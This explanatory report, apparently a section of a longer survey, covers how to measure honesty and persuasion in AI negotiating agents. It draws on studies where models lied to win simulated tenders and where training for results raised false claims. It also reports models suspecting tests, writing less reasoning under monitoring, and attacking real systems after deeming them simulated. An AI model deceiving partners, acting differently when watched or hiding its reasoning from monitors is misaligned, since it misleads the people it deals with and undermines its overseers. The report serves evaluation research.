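| The seller truthfully says the brakes are new | Truthful and persuasive | Truthful but unpersuasive |
| The seller says the brakes are new but knows they are worn | Untruthful and persuasive | Untruthful and unpersuasive |

Persuasion and honesty can be scored separately, and language models sometimes do poorly on both. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played sellers who knew both sides' price limits, while the buyers knew only their own. A judge model rated the sellers' claims about their limits as misleading on average, yet the sellers kept only 29% of the gain from trade. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), one negotiation that included a false claim about costs ended without a trade, after the seller refused a final price that would have earned it 3.6 and the buyer 0.6.

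### Can listeners tell?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Champion debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21p, and professional fundraisers by 7p.

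The models' advantage seems to come mostly from how much information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human message lengths and typing speeds, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

Accuracy seemed to matter less. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. This doesn't prove that false claims work as well as true ones, because the groups differed in other ways and the researchers didn't deliberately vary accuracy. But it fits with another finding, that the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation ($r = 0.05$) with listeners' impression that their partner had "lied or made things up". An evaluator therefore can't use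 listeners' trust as a measure of honesty.

### Checking each claim

The most direct method is to check every factual claim and report accuracy next to the persuasion score. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) did this for 466,769 claims that 19 models made to 76,977 people. A language model with web search scored the claims and rated 81% of them as accurate. On a sample, its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers ($r = 0.84$).

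Changes that made the models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The most persuasive of eight prompts told the model to argue with facts and evidence. With this prompt, 62% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. The researchers also estimated what would happen if they combined all the most persuasive settings:

| | Average setting | Most persuasive settings |
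|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that are inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about 0.9 inaccurate claims per conversation in the average setting and 6.6 in the most persuasive one. The number of accurate claims also rises, from about 4.7 to 15.5. The extra persuasion could therefore come from the additional accurate claims, the additional inaccurate ones, or both.

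Two of the experiments suggest that the false claims are mostly a side effect. In one, telling a large Llama model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test of whether fabrication helps because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. In the other, training Llama models to imitate successful conversations made their claims more accurate without noticeably changing their persuasiveness.

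Fact-checking measures accuracy, which is not quite honesty. A seller who repeats a mistaken inspection report makes a false claim sincerely.

### Comparing what a model says with what it believes

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for lies by comparing a model's statement under pressure with its answer when it has no reason to mislead. In each of about 1,500 examples, one prompt gives the model an incentive to say something false, for instance in a press statement. The researchers separately ask the model about the same fact three times in a neutral way. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions to check that the answers are consistent.

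A judge model then works out which position each answer takes. If $S$ is the statement under pressure, $B$ is the belief from the neutral questions and $T$ is the truth, then

$$\text{lie} \iff S \neq B, \qquad \text{inaccurate belief} \iff B \neq T.$$

A seller agent is inaccurate but honest if it calls a frame sound because it believes a mistaken inspection report. It is lying if it says this while believing the frame is cracked.

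Among ten prominent models from 2024 and early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. Human labels for 150 examples matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

An evasive model can look honest if judged by its lie rate alone, because dodging the question doesn't count as a lie. No model in the main comparison was clearly honest in more than 46% of examples. The benchmark excludes omissions.

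MASK measures honesty but not persuasion, since nobody responds to the model's statement. Most of the ways it pressures models to lie are also unlike bargaining. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure, one of which is asking the model to write misinformation. The kind closest to negotiation gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user a false story. In that case MASK doesn't need to ask the model separately what it believes, because the facts are already in the prompt.

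An evaluator could adapt this to a negotiation by telling the seller agent that the bicycle's frame is cracked. After the agent describes the frame to the buyer, the evaluator asks a copy of the agent about it in a neutral setting. The evaluator can then compare the two descriptions to determine whether the agent lied, and use the price to determine whether it persuaded the buyer.

### Running the same agent under an honesty rule

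Even with both measurements, an evaluator doesn't know how much of the agent's success depended on misrepresentation. To find out, the evaluator can run the same agent with and without a rule against false or misleading statements, keeping the goods, price limits and partners the same. The rule should let the agent keep its own limit private, or the test would also measure how much the agent loses by revealing it. A third version, in which the agent makes offers but sends no messages, shows what it earns without persuasion.

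Suppose two seller agents each negotiate the sale of 100 bicycles, with $40 of gain to divide on each bicycle. Failed negotiations count as zero, and all the numbers are invented.

| Average gain per bicycle | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Offers only | $16 | $16 |
| Messages, with the honesty rule | $21 | $22 |
| Messages, without the rule | $24 | $22 |

Without the rule, talking earns Agent A an extra $8 and Agent B an extra $6. The share of this extra gain that disappears under the rule is

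$$\frac{U_{\text{free}} - U_{\text{rule}}}{U_{\text{free}} - U_{\text{offers}}},$$

where each $U$ is the average gain in one version. This is $3/8$, or about 38%, for Agent A and zero for Agent B. A persuasion score would rank Agent A higher, but Agent B gains more from honest persuasion, $6 compared with $5.

This calculation works only if the agent follows the rule. When Taraz and colleagues told their agents never to lie, the agents made just as many false claims, so the evaluator should still check each claim. The rule could also make the agent refuse to argue, and the lost gain would then partly measure refusals rather than how much weaker the agent's honest arguments are.

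### What a truth rule removed

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design outside negotiation. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with GPT-4o, which argued for or against it. In one experiment the model had permission to lie, and in another it had to "always use accurate and truthful arguments".

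| | Permission to lie | Truth rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | 11.9 points | 4.6 points |
| Fall in belief when arguing against it | 12.9 points | 11.0 points |
| False claims when arguing for it | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims when arguing against it | 4.5% | 4.0% |

The rule reduced the model's success at promoting conspiracy theories by about 62%. It had little effect on arguing against them, and that difference could be due to chance. Without the rule, the model's persuasion scores on the two tasks would have been about equal.

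Refusals account for a large part of the 62%. In about 15% of the conversations under the rule, the model did not argue for the theory and often argued against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its original effect, so the loss from having to use true arguments was closer to 36%. That figure is uncertain because the two experiments had different participants and the model may have refused mainly when the theory was hardest to defend truthfully.

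Some of the remaining effect came from deception. A fact-checking model classified 91% of the participants' theories as false, so a model that promoted one with true statements was usually paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Under the rule, belief in the theory rose by 5.1 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. The experiment therefore measures how much the model relied on false statements, not how much it relied on deception. An honesty rule for negotiators would also need to forbid paltering, which is much harder to check.

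Costello and colleagues also allowed four newer models to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told these models to promote a theory.

| Model | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions. Among the other three, the model that made the fewest false claims changed people's minds the most, although the three differ in many other ways.

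*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) also assigned persuaders to steer people towards either correct or incorrect answers, on a quiz they took for a reward. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than paid humans in both cases, raising people's scores when it argued for correct answers and lowering them when it argued for incorrect ones. Its persuasiveness faded over repeated interactions, while the humans' did not.

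Assigning a model the side it must argue makes misleading persuasion easy to identify, since the researcher knows which answer is wrong. But this method measures how well a model can mislead when told to, not how often it would choose to mislead in order to win.

### Does training for results increase false claims?

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether models start making false claims when training rewards only success. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters who chose between competing messages, and the models learned from the winning ones. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

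A judge model compared the messages with the original product descriptions, biographies and news articles. El and Zou tried two training methods on both models in all three tasks, and the rate of false claims rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The two exceptions were in Llama's social media posts, which became more popular while the rate of false claims fell from 7.8% to 6.6% with one method and to 5.5% with the other.

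The percentage increases can make small changes look large. One method raised Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales pitches by 57%, from 0.91% to 1.43%, or from about 9 to 15 pitches in 1,024. The trained model won only 50.08% of its contests with the untrained one, so the additional misrepresentation brought almost no advantage. All of these messages were one-way, so a customer could not ask a question or catch the seller in a contradiction, as a negotiating partner could.

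*Used Car Salesbots?* trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its share of the gain in negotiations of up to six rounds. In each round, the buyer and seller both named a price and could send a message. GPT-5.2 scored the trained model's honesty about its own price limit from 0 to 4. In the setting it had trained for, a trained seller raised the price by 35% to 47% of the available gain, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72. With one method, the average price was above the buyer's limit. A trained buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the gain, and its honesty score fell by 0.35.

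To see how much the agents relied on words, the researchers removed the messages and left only the offers. The effect depended on whether they had trained the agents with CISPO or GRPO. When only the buyer knew both limits, the buyer trained with CISPO paid less than an even split by 22% of the gain with messages and by 1% without them. For the buyer trained with GRPO, the difference was about 15% in both cases. In the same setting, the seller trained with CISPO reached a deal in 63% of negotiations with messages and 2.5% without them. Language therefore contributed a lot to the results of the agents trained with CISPO. Removing the messages cannot show whether honest language would have worked equally well, but running the same agents under an honesty rule would.

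The honesty scores may also penalize hard bargaining as if it were lying. In one example, the untrained and trained models sent nearly identical pleasantries while selling salt. The trained seller opened at $7.00, above the buyer's limit of $6.17, and spoke of a "mutually agreeable deal". The judge gave the untrained seller 2 out of 4 and the trained one 0, the score for an outright lie. If the judge often treats an aggressive price as a lie, part of the measured fall in honesty reflects harder bargaining.

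Judges differed in how often they gave sellers the lowest honesty score. In 640 negotiations between untrained models, GPT-5.2 gave it to about 3% of sellers, GLM 5.2 to 13% and Claude Fable 5 to 25%. Scores from both GPT-5.2 and GLM 5.2 showed that training lowered honesty, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

*PieArena* (2026) examines whether lying is associated with better results in negotiations over several issues, using 3,270 runs that ended in a deal that benefited both sides. Telling one more lie per message than the other side was associated with a share of the gain that was 3.2 percentage points larger. For a more typical difference of 0.575 lies per message, the share was about 1.9 points larger. The side with the better reputation score tended to get less.

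The analysis accounts for the models and the scenario, but it shows only a correlation, since an agent in a strong position might both lie more and get more. It also leaves out failed negotiations, so it can't show whether lying benefits an agent once lost deals are counted.

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that learned "sophisticated linguistic persuasion" from economic rewards and got more than twice the gain of much larger models. This is strong evidence of bargaining skill but not of honesty or dishonesty, because an economic reward is the same for a true claim and a false one if they lead to the same price.

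### Is overstating a minimum price dishonest?

Negotiators often bluff about the lowest price they would accept, and many people regard this as a normal part of negotiating. Evaluators could borrow a distinction from the American Bar Association's (ABA) model rules for lawyers. According to ABA Journal's *Rules of the Game*, Rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer acting for a client to lie to others about the law or a material fact. The official comment adds that, by accepted convention, estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement are ordinarily not statements of material fact.

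A lawyer can therefore usually overstate the least a client will accept, but cannot lie about a cost. The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (2024) gives an example from the ABA's Formal Opinion 06-439, in which a lawyer misstates a cost that is actually $20 per employee. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* also treats a false cost figure as beyond "permissible posturing".

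Lawyers disagree about how far this tolerance extends. Indisputably's *Negotiation Ethics for Real World Interactions (Part II)* stresses the word "ordinarily" and argues that two ABA opinions treat a client's actual bottom line as material. The Oregon State Bar quotes the ABA's summary of the wider debate, in which some commentators demand honesty and good faith while others consider deception inherent in negotiation. The rules don't bind AI agents, but they are a useful record of what experienced negotiators expect from each other.

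A negotiation over a loaf of bread in *Used Car Salesbots?* shows how much the standard for honesty matters. Claude Opus 4.7 played both sides. The seller could get $1.32 for the loaf elsewhere, the buyer could buy one elsewhere for $2.64, and neither knew the other's figure. They agreed on $2.30, which gave the seller 74% of their combined gain. The strict standard in the table is the usual definition of a lie.

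| Statement | Strict standard | Bargaining convention |
|---|---|---|
| Seller: "I can't go below $2.30" | Lie | Tolerated |
| Seller: $1.50 "barely covers the flour and time" | Lie, according to the study | Not tolerated if false |
| Buyer: bread is available elsewhere "for under $2.65" | True | True |

The seller told two lies by the strict standard, and GPT-5.2 gave it 0 out of 4. It told at most one by the bargaining convention, and that one is doubtful. The study treats the claim about flour and time as false because $1.50 is more than $1.32. But $1.32 is what the seller could get from someone else, not what the loaf cost to make, and the scenarios specify only price limits. To apply the convention, an evaluator would have to give the seller a production cost and check its claims against that.

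The 0–4 scale measures honesty about an agent's price limit, the subject on which the convention is most lenient. Some of the fall in honesty after training may therefore be bluffing that the convention allows. An evaluator could avoid this ambiguity by reporting false statements about price limits separately from those about costs, quality and other facts.

Both standards miss some misleading omissions. Under the comment in Kansas 16th Judicial District's *Rule 4.1*, a lawyer generally has no duty to tell the other side relevant facts, although failing to act can sometimes amount to misrepresentation.

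The main argument for tolerating bluffs about price is that experienced negotiators don't take them literally. The results in *Used Car Salesbots?* partly support this for language models. Agents that didn't know the other side's limit still got more than half of the gain against better-informed partners, although GPT-5.2 rated them as slightly too trusting. But a shopper who has never haggled may believe a seller who claims not to be able to go below $2.30, so the strict standard is better for an agent that deals with such people.

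## Do honesty scores from games predict behaviour in real negotiations?

No published study seems to have compared the same agent's honesty in a game and in a similar negotiation with real consequences. The indirect evidence is a reason for caution, because a model's honesty can change a great deal with its instructions and with what the other parties know. Some experiments come closer to real use. The only one that scored honesty had agents bid for contracts, and it ended before anyone did the work. Another had agents trade on people's behalf and led to real exchanges, but it did not score the agents' honesty.

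### Why the error could go either way

A game may make a model look less honest than it would be in a real negotiation. Diplomacy players all know that the rules allow lying, and a well-timed false promise can help a player win. People who bluff at poker do not necessarily cheat their customers, and a model may likewise lie in games but not in real negotiations.

A game may also make a model look more honest. In the game with four rooms, the informed agent gained half an apple on average by keeping quiet, and GPT-5.6 Terra nearly always gave up that advantage. It might behave differently if a large contract were at stake and its operator had told it to maximise profit. Lies are also easier to hide in many real negotiations. Diplomacy reveals every order at the end of the turn, while a buyer may not discover a cracked frame for months.

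### Lying to win a tender

In September 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 200 documents about misbehaviour by agents that run on Chinese models. The story, which AsiaOne carried as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026), describes one case in which agents using models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about their capabilities to win a simulated business tender, then "doubled down" when told to try again.

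The case comes from *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. GPT-5 made false claims in a larger share of sessions than any other model, so the problem is not specific to Chinese models.

Ying and colleagues wrote 50 tenders for work in different industries. In each, a client states its needs and two agents bid for the job. Each bidder has a private profile with its true abilities, limits, costs and timelines, and its only goal is to win. GPT-4o plays both the client, which sees only what the bidders write, and an auditor, which also sees the profiles and marks deceptive claims. The session ends when the client picks a winner, so a bidder that wins by lying never has to do the work.

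The researchers explicitly allowed some agents to deceive and did not mention deception to others. They also let each agent study the record of one session and rewrite its own strategy, which the table calls "told to try again". The table shows how many sessions contained at least one false claim, and how often the agents that were told nothing about deception won.

| Model | Deception allowed | Deception not mentioned | Not mentioned, after one revision | Tenders won before and after the revision |
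|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 94% | 98% | 6%, 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 90% | 96% | 4%, 36% |
| Qwen3-Max | 94% | 88% | 94% | 8%, 44% |
| Kimi K2 | 94% | 88% | 92% | 2%, 32% |
| Grok 4 | 90% | 86% | 90% | 10%, 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92% | 84% | 92% | 4%, 20% |

Without permission to deceive, the agents lied in an average of 88% of sessions. Giving them permission raised the average to 94%, as did a single revision without permission.

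It is much less clear that lying won them the tenders. The share of sessions with a false claim rose by about five percentage points after the revision, while the average win rate rose from 6% to 37%. The agents may have learned other things about what the client liked. Gemini won every tender when the researchers guided its revision towards honesty.

Even that result is hard to interpret. The auditor counted 5.3 to 5.4 deceptive claims per session for Gemini and Kimi after honesty-guided revisions, compared with about 3.7 after unguided ones. Ying and colleagues take the higher count as a sign that honest bidders need more rhetorical effort, but they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. Either the guidance led the agents to make more deceptive claims, or the auditor was counting claims that weren't deceptive.

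Another measure has a similar problem. In the simplest version of the tender, each bidder sends one proposal, so the share of turns with deceptive content should equal the share of sessions with a false claim. But the share of turns ranges from 36% to 78%, and the share of sessions from 84% to 98%. The finding that false claims were very common would hold even if the auditor's error were fairly large, but the smaller differences between conditions might not.

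The consequences would also be different in a real tender, where a winner that cannot do the work may lose its fee and have to pay damages. Suppose an honest bid has a 10% chance of winning and a false one has a 40% chance. The contract earns the winner \$50,000, but a winner whose lie comes out loses \$100,000 instead. If the client discovers the lie with probability $c$, the expected profits in thousands of dollars are

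$$\text{honest: } 0.1 \times 50 = 5, \qquad \text{false: } 0.4\,[50(1-c) - 100c] = 20 - 60c.$$

Lying benefits an agent only if $c$ is below one quarter. In the simulated tenders $c$ was zero, because the session ended before anyone could discover a lie. An agent might therefore be much more honest in a real tender if it weighs these losses, but not if it writes whatever sounds most impressive.

### Changing one thing at a time

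The best way to find out what a score depends on is to change one feature of the test and keep the rest the same. Several experiments in earlier sections did this, and the effects vary greatly.

| What the researchers changed | What they measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed deception in a tender | Sessions with a false claim, six models | 88% | 94% |
| Told an agent to deceive when necessary in the conquest game C2C | Negotiations with deception | 21% | 83% |
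| Told everyone that one agent knew which room was harmful | Deceptive runs, GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 0% |
| Made the harmful room eliminate its victims | Deceptive runs, Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 76% |

Permission to lie had a small effect in the tenders, partly because the agents already lied in nearly every session. The two results from the four-room game are among the larger effects for each change, and some other models barely reacted.

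The threat of elimination raised the harm to the victims but not the informed agent's gain from deceiving them. It therefore provides no evidence about whether a model that is honest when half an apple is at stake would stay honest when it could gain something more valuable. It is also unclear what a language model would count as more valuable, since it does not keep what it wins. Raising the stakes only changes the wording of the prompt unless the model's environment convinces it that somebody will really gain or lose.

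None of these experiments changed only whether the agents believed the negotiation was real. An evaluator could do this by keeping the goods, price limits, partners and goals the same while telling half the agents that they are in a simulation and the other half that two people will exchange the goods afterwards. If both groups deceive equally often, the score is more likely to predict behaviour in real negotiations. But the test works only if the agents believe what they are told, and newer models are often suspicious.

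### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In one test of whether a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 behaved as intended, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in such a test, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

A model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or behave the same way regardless. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a stricter measure. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts met this standard,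 up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect of awareness on the model's behaviour.

Without that estimate, a headline honesty score may be almost useless for predicting what the model does when it suspects nothing. If a model suspects a test in a share $a$ of negotiations, its overall rate of deception is

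$$D = a D_{\text{suspects}} + (1 - a) D_{\text{unsuspecting}}.$$

Suppose $a$ is 96% and the model deceives its partner in 100 of 1,000 negotiations, a rate of 10%. The model is unsuspecting in only 40 of the 1,000. The overall rate could be 10% whether it deceived its partner in all 40 of those or in none.

Reporting the two groups separately would help, but it would not isolate the effect of suspicion, because crude scenarios may both make a model more suspicious and give it the strongest incentive to lie. To separate the two causes, an evaluator has to vary suspicion directly, for example by making the same scenario more or less realistic.

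The usual worry is that models behave better when they suspect a test. OpenAI has acknowledged that a model that notices a test may give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A seller agent might mention the crack in a bicycle frame because a hidden crack seems like part of an honesty test. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) describes an OpenAI experiment that comes close to changing only whether agents suspect a test. Agents wrote noticeably less of their reasoning when OpenAI told them that a monitor was watching. This shows that the agents reacted to being watched, but not that they became more honest.

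Researchers can disagree about this even when they study the same models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but disagreed about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of the evaluation.

Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse, because it may conclude that nobody will get hurt. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, without a valid justification, that its targets were simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*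 (2026) describes four more cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told they were in a simulation. A negotiating agent could likewise mistake a real customer for a simulated one.

Dismissing bad behaviour in tests because the model may see them as simulations would be too generous. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. "It's only a simulation" may therefore be an excuse rather than the reason for the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

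That advice applies less well to Diplomacy, because the rules allow a model to break a promise to France, whereas a model that attacks outsiders does something its test did not permit. A lie in Diplomacy is better evidence of how the model would behave in real use if the model justifies it by saying that France is not real than if it says that the rules allow lying. The model could use the first justification for lying to any customer it mistakes for a simulation.

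Openly competitive games probably exaggerate how much a model would deceive people in ordinary use, and tests that resemble an ethics exam probably understate it. This judgement is based on the cues each kind of test gives a model, and nobody has measured either bias for negotiation.

Evaluators also can't rely on a model to mention that it suspects it is being tested. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that in an evaluation by Apollo Research, GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have been less suspicious, or it may have kept its suspicions out of the text. 凤凰网 reports that UK AISI found recent models better than earlier ones at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

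This also matters for honesty scores, because several studies in earlier sections used written reasoning as evidence of intent. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind UK AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A private note that reveals a planned lie is still good evidence of intent to deceive, but a note that reveals no such plan is becoming weaker evidence that the model was sincere.

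### Agents that trade for people

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) makes its test more convincing by simulating a whole market, in which customers' agents search for businesses, make enquiries, sometimes negotiate, and complete a transaction. The researchers measured how much the participants gained and how vulnerable the agents were to manipulation. Because the customers and businesses come from synthetic data, an evaluator could compare a business agent's claims with the data behind them. But the transactions exist only in the simulation, so a bad deal has no consequences for a real customer.

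For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees in December 2025 about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each employee then got a Claude agent with \$100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without asking the employees for approval. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and told the participants only afterwards which one was real. In that one, the agents made 186 deals worth just over \$4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person.

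The agents' statements could in principle be checked, because Anthropic had interviews recording what each seller had told their agent, and the buyers eventually saw the goods. In one negotiation, an agent selling a folding bicycle volunteered that the bicycle was about ten years old and needed some work. In another, an agent apologised for a slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic calls such details "confabulated" and suspects that Claude was playing the role of a person online. The excuse resembles Cicero's story about its girlfriend, and it had no obvious benefit for the agent's owner.

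Anthropic did not score honesty, so nobody knows how common such statements were or whether any of them affected a price. Participants' satisfaction cannot substitute for an honesty score, because people who do not notice that they got a worse deal may also not notice that someone misled them. In the two versions that mixed models, people whose agent used the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse deals than those with Claude Opus 4.5. For example, the same broken bicycle sold for \$65 through Opus and \$38 through Haiku. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is fair to both sides.

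The results of telling an agent to bargain hard also differed between a game and a real market. In C2C, an agent told to propose ambitious deals in its own favour won more of its games. In Project Deal, asking agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or at what price, once Anthropic accounted for those sellers' higher initial asking prices. The comparison is rough, because participants chose their own instructions and, with only 69 people, a moderate effect could easily go undetected. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a prompt will have the same effect in a market as in a game.

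Project Deal is also weak evidence that agents keep their agreements. The deals went through because people brought in the goods, and those people were colleagues who would see each other again. The agents never had to choose between keeping a promise and making a better deal later, as Cicero did every turn. Anthropic also notes that it did not make the market especially competitive, and that agents working for companies might have very different incentives.

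A better test would give each seller agent a private record of the goods, as in the simulated tenders, and have people exchange the goods afterwards, as in Project Deal. It would also let agents cancel or change a deal before the exchange, so that keeping it was a choice. The researchers would need to compensate buyers for any lies, but that would be cheap if the median price were \$12, as in Project Deal.

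### What a test report should state

Until such tests exist, readers have to judge how far a score applies to their own use. They can do this only if the evaluator reports the conditions under which the model was tested.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Definition | Separate rates for false statements, broken commitments and omissions, and whether bluffs about price limits count |
| Private information | What each party knew, when it learned it, and whether it was free to share it |
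| Incentives | What the agent could gain by deceiving its partner and what it would lose if caught |
| Judge error | How many honest cases the judge flags and how many deceptive ones it misses, measured in the same setting |
| Number of runs | Runs for each model and condition, with a margin of error |
| Partners | Which models or people were on the other side, and whether they could ask questions, walk away or retaliate |
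| Framing | The full instructions, how often the model suspected a test, and the result under at least one other framing |

Judge error deserves particular care when someone compares a game with a market. If a judge catches a share $r$ of deceptive negotiations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest ones, the rate it reports is

$$\text{reported rate} = r d + f(1 - d), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \frac{\text{reported rate} - f}{r - f},$$

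where $d$ is the true rate. Take a judge with $r = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$. If agents deceive their partners in 20% of negotiations in a game and 2% in a market, the judge reports 24% and 11.4%. Deception has fallen by nine tenths, but the reported rate has only halved, because most of the cases flagged in the market are false alarms.

UK AISI took a sensible approach to monitoring for cheating in its tests. It revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, estimated how much cheating the monitor missed by testing it on cases that people had found by hand, and described the results as lower bounds. These lower bounds are valid only if the remaining false alarms are rare.

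How much deception a perfect score can rule out depends on the number of runs. If an agent deceives its partner with probability $p$ in each negotiation, the chance of seeing no deception in $n$ independent negotiations is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of roughly $p = 3/n$. An agent with a clean record in 50 negotiations could therefore have a deception rate of up to about 6%, or 6,000 deceptions in 100,000 negotiations. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, an evaluator would need about 3,000 negotiations with no deception.

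The following invented numbers illustrate a useful result for a seller agent. In 400 sales to GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent knew of a crack in the frame that would cost \$30 to repair and faced no penalty for hiding it. It made a false statement about the frame in 6% of the sales and left out the crack after a direct question in another 11%, with a margin of error of two to three points after correction for judge error. In 400 more sales that the agent believed were real, the rates were 5% and 4%. A shop could learn from this that believing a sale is real has little effect on how often the agent lies but makes it less likely to omit the crack.
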